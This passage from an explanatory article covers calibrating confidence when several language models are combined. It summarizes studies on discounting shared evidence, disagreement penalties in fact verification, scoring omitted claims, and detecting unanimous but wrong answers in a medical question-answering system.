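and if they differ, the system returns the more confident answer with log odds of

w |ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|

With *w* = 1, this multiplies the odds as described above, which treats the models' evidence as independent. A smaller *w* discounts evidence that the models share.

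Elahi and colleagues tested 30 model pairs on five datasets, using open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The fitted *w* was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. If two models agree with 90% confidence each, a *w* of 0.65 lowers their combined confidence from 98.8% to 94.6%. If one is 90% confident and the other prefers a different answer with 60% confidence, the same *w* lowers it from 86% to 76%.

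The discount roughly halved the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The error fell from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.063 with self-reported confidence. The discount doesn't change which answer wins and hardly changes how the system ranks questions by confidence, so its main benefit is to give the user a more accurate confidence figure.

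The models always had to choose an answer, so the experiments don't cover explicit abstentions. A model with 50% confidence has log odds of zero and changes nothing, as in the earlier example. But a model that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time. If it agrees with a 90% confident model, the formula with *w* = 1 lowers the combined confidence to 75%, although a random guess is no evidence against the answer. This happens because the formula treats two wrong answers as if they always matched. If wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other three options, the correct combined confidence is 90%, the same as without the guesser.

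### Disagreement and silence as reasons for less confidence

A system can also subtract a penalty from its confidence when its members disagree. *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) describes a fact-checking system that does this and accepts a claim only if its confidence exceeds a calibrated threshold. With the expected share of false claims among accepted claims limited to 2%, the system accepted 71.7% of true claims, compared with 47.4% for simpler methods.

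Preserving doubt in the score therefore let the system accept more claims, probably because the penalty moves doubtful claims down the ranking and the threshold can then be less strict for the others. Whether a don't-know answer contributes to such a penalty again depends on how the software records it. If two members give a claim 0.9, recording the third member's "I don't know" as 0.5 counts as disagreement, but recording it as a missing score leaves the other two in perfect agreement.

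Lower confidence is a mistake, however, if a member is silent for reasons unrelated to the claim. Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Verification*, studied this in a mixture of agents. Their method splits the synthesis into single claims and gives each claim a support score, the average of

e = max(0, probability that the response implies the claim − probability that it contradicts the claim)

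over the models, using each response's most supportive sentence. A response that never mentions the claim scores about zero, and so does one that contradicts it. If one of three models knows an obscure fact and the other two don't mention it, the fact gets a support of about one third, as it would if both had denied it.

Leaving a claim out of a long answer is much weaker evidence of doubt than replying "I don't know" to a direct question, since a long answer such as a biography omits most of what its author knows. A system could directly ask the models that left out the claim whether it is true, and they would then agree, disagree or explicitly abstain.

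Rahali and colleagues also found that recording a missing test as neutral can raise a claim's risk score. In an extended version of the method, a model compares the claim with plausible alternatives, such as a different date, and the claim's total risk is the highest of several risk scores. If the comparison fails to run and the software records a tie, the formula gives that test a risk of 0.5. A claim with an agreement risk of 0.1 then gets a total risk of 0.5. They solve this by leaving missing tests out of the calculation.

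So the same value of 0.5 pulls an average towards the middle, changes nothing in a product of odds when the base rate is even, and keeps the result from falling below 0.5 when the system uses the highest risk estimate.

The researchers calibrated thresholds to control the chance that an answer would contain any unsupported claim. On biographies, the method met all six of its targets on average, but it kept only 1.7–9.8% of the supported claims and left 30–75% of the answers empty. On medical questions, with a target of 90% fully supported answers, it kept 37.3% of the supported claims and just missed the target, at 89.8%. Calibration can make a confidence score reliable, but if the score barely distinguishes true claims from false ones, few claims can be kept.

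### Unanimous answers that are wrong

When every instance gives the same answer, there is no disagreement to penalise or abstention to count. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measures how often such answers are wrong in a medical system that draws eight responses per question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. If the responses disagree, the system retrieves documents and asks again until all eight agree, for up to eight rounds.

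| Test | Questions with a unanimous first round | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical part | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

The agreement share is 100% for all of these answers. On the expert-level questions, a user who took that figure as the system's confidence would be misled roughly four times in five.

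Across all questions, agreement in the final round is almost useless as a sign that an answer is correct, because the system repeats rounds until the answers agree. The prompt for later rounds also includes an instruction to answer "towards lower entropy", which amounts to a request for less variety. On MedQA, the error rate rose from 13.4% for answers that were unanimous at once to 58.2% for those that became unanimous in the fourth round.

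Wang and colleagues compare signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On all MedQA questions, final agreement had an AUROC of 0.512, and a score based on the whole history of the discussion reached 0.696. Agreement in the first round alone reached 0.677, so a system can get most of that improvement by recording the first votes, without the new method.

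First-round agreement can't help with questions on which the first round was unanimous, so Wang and colleagues looked for doubt in two other places:

- *Coherence of the reasons.* A language model that judges whether one sentence implies another compares the conclusions of the eight explanations. If the answer rests on knowledge, the explanations should support one another, while a shared mistake may come with eight different justifications. This signal scored 0.587 on MedQA.
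- *Counter-evidence.* The system searches for documents that support other answers, shows them to the model and asks all eight instances again. The signal is the share of instances that keep their answer, and it scored 0.642.

Together the two signals scored 0.685. The probability the model assigned to its own text scored 0.680 and needs no extra search. Adding it to the other two raised the score to 0.730.

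Across the first three tests in the table, counter-evidence changed the majority answer in 14.0–26.5% of the wrong cases and 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. Irrelevant documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong answers on MedQA, so the content of the evidence matters. But right answers are much more common than wrong ones, so a change of answer is only limited evidence of an error. With neutrally worded instructions on MedQA, the evidence overturned 12.0% of the 100 wrong unanimous answers and 3.6% of the 646 right ones, or about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones. An overturned answer was more likely than average to be wrong, but it was still right about two thirds of the time. A change of answer should therefore lower the system's confidence or send the question to a doctor, but should not automatically replace the original answer.

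Wang and colleagues used the combined score to decide which unanimous answers to release. They set a 15% limit on the error rate and calibrated the score threshold on half of the questions. On the other half, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions, with an observed error rate of 9.0%. Answering all of them would have given an error rate of 13.4%, still below the limit. About 81% of the answers it withheld must therefore have been correct.

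With more labelled questions for calibration, the system answered 89% of the unanimous questions under the same limit. It could also meet a stricter limit of 10%, but at that limit it answered only 22% of the unanimous questions. All the models tested had about 8 billion parameters, and all the questions were multiple choice. Larger models should make fewer unanimous mistakes on these tests.
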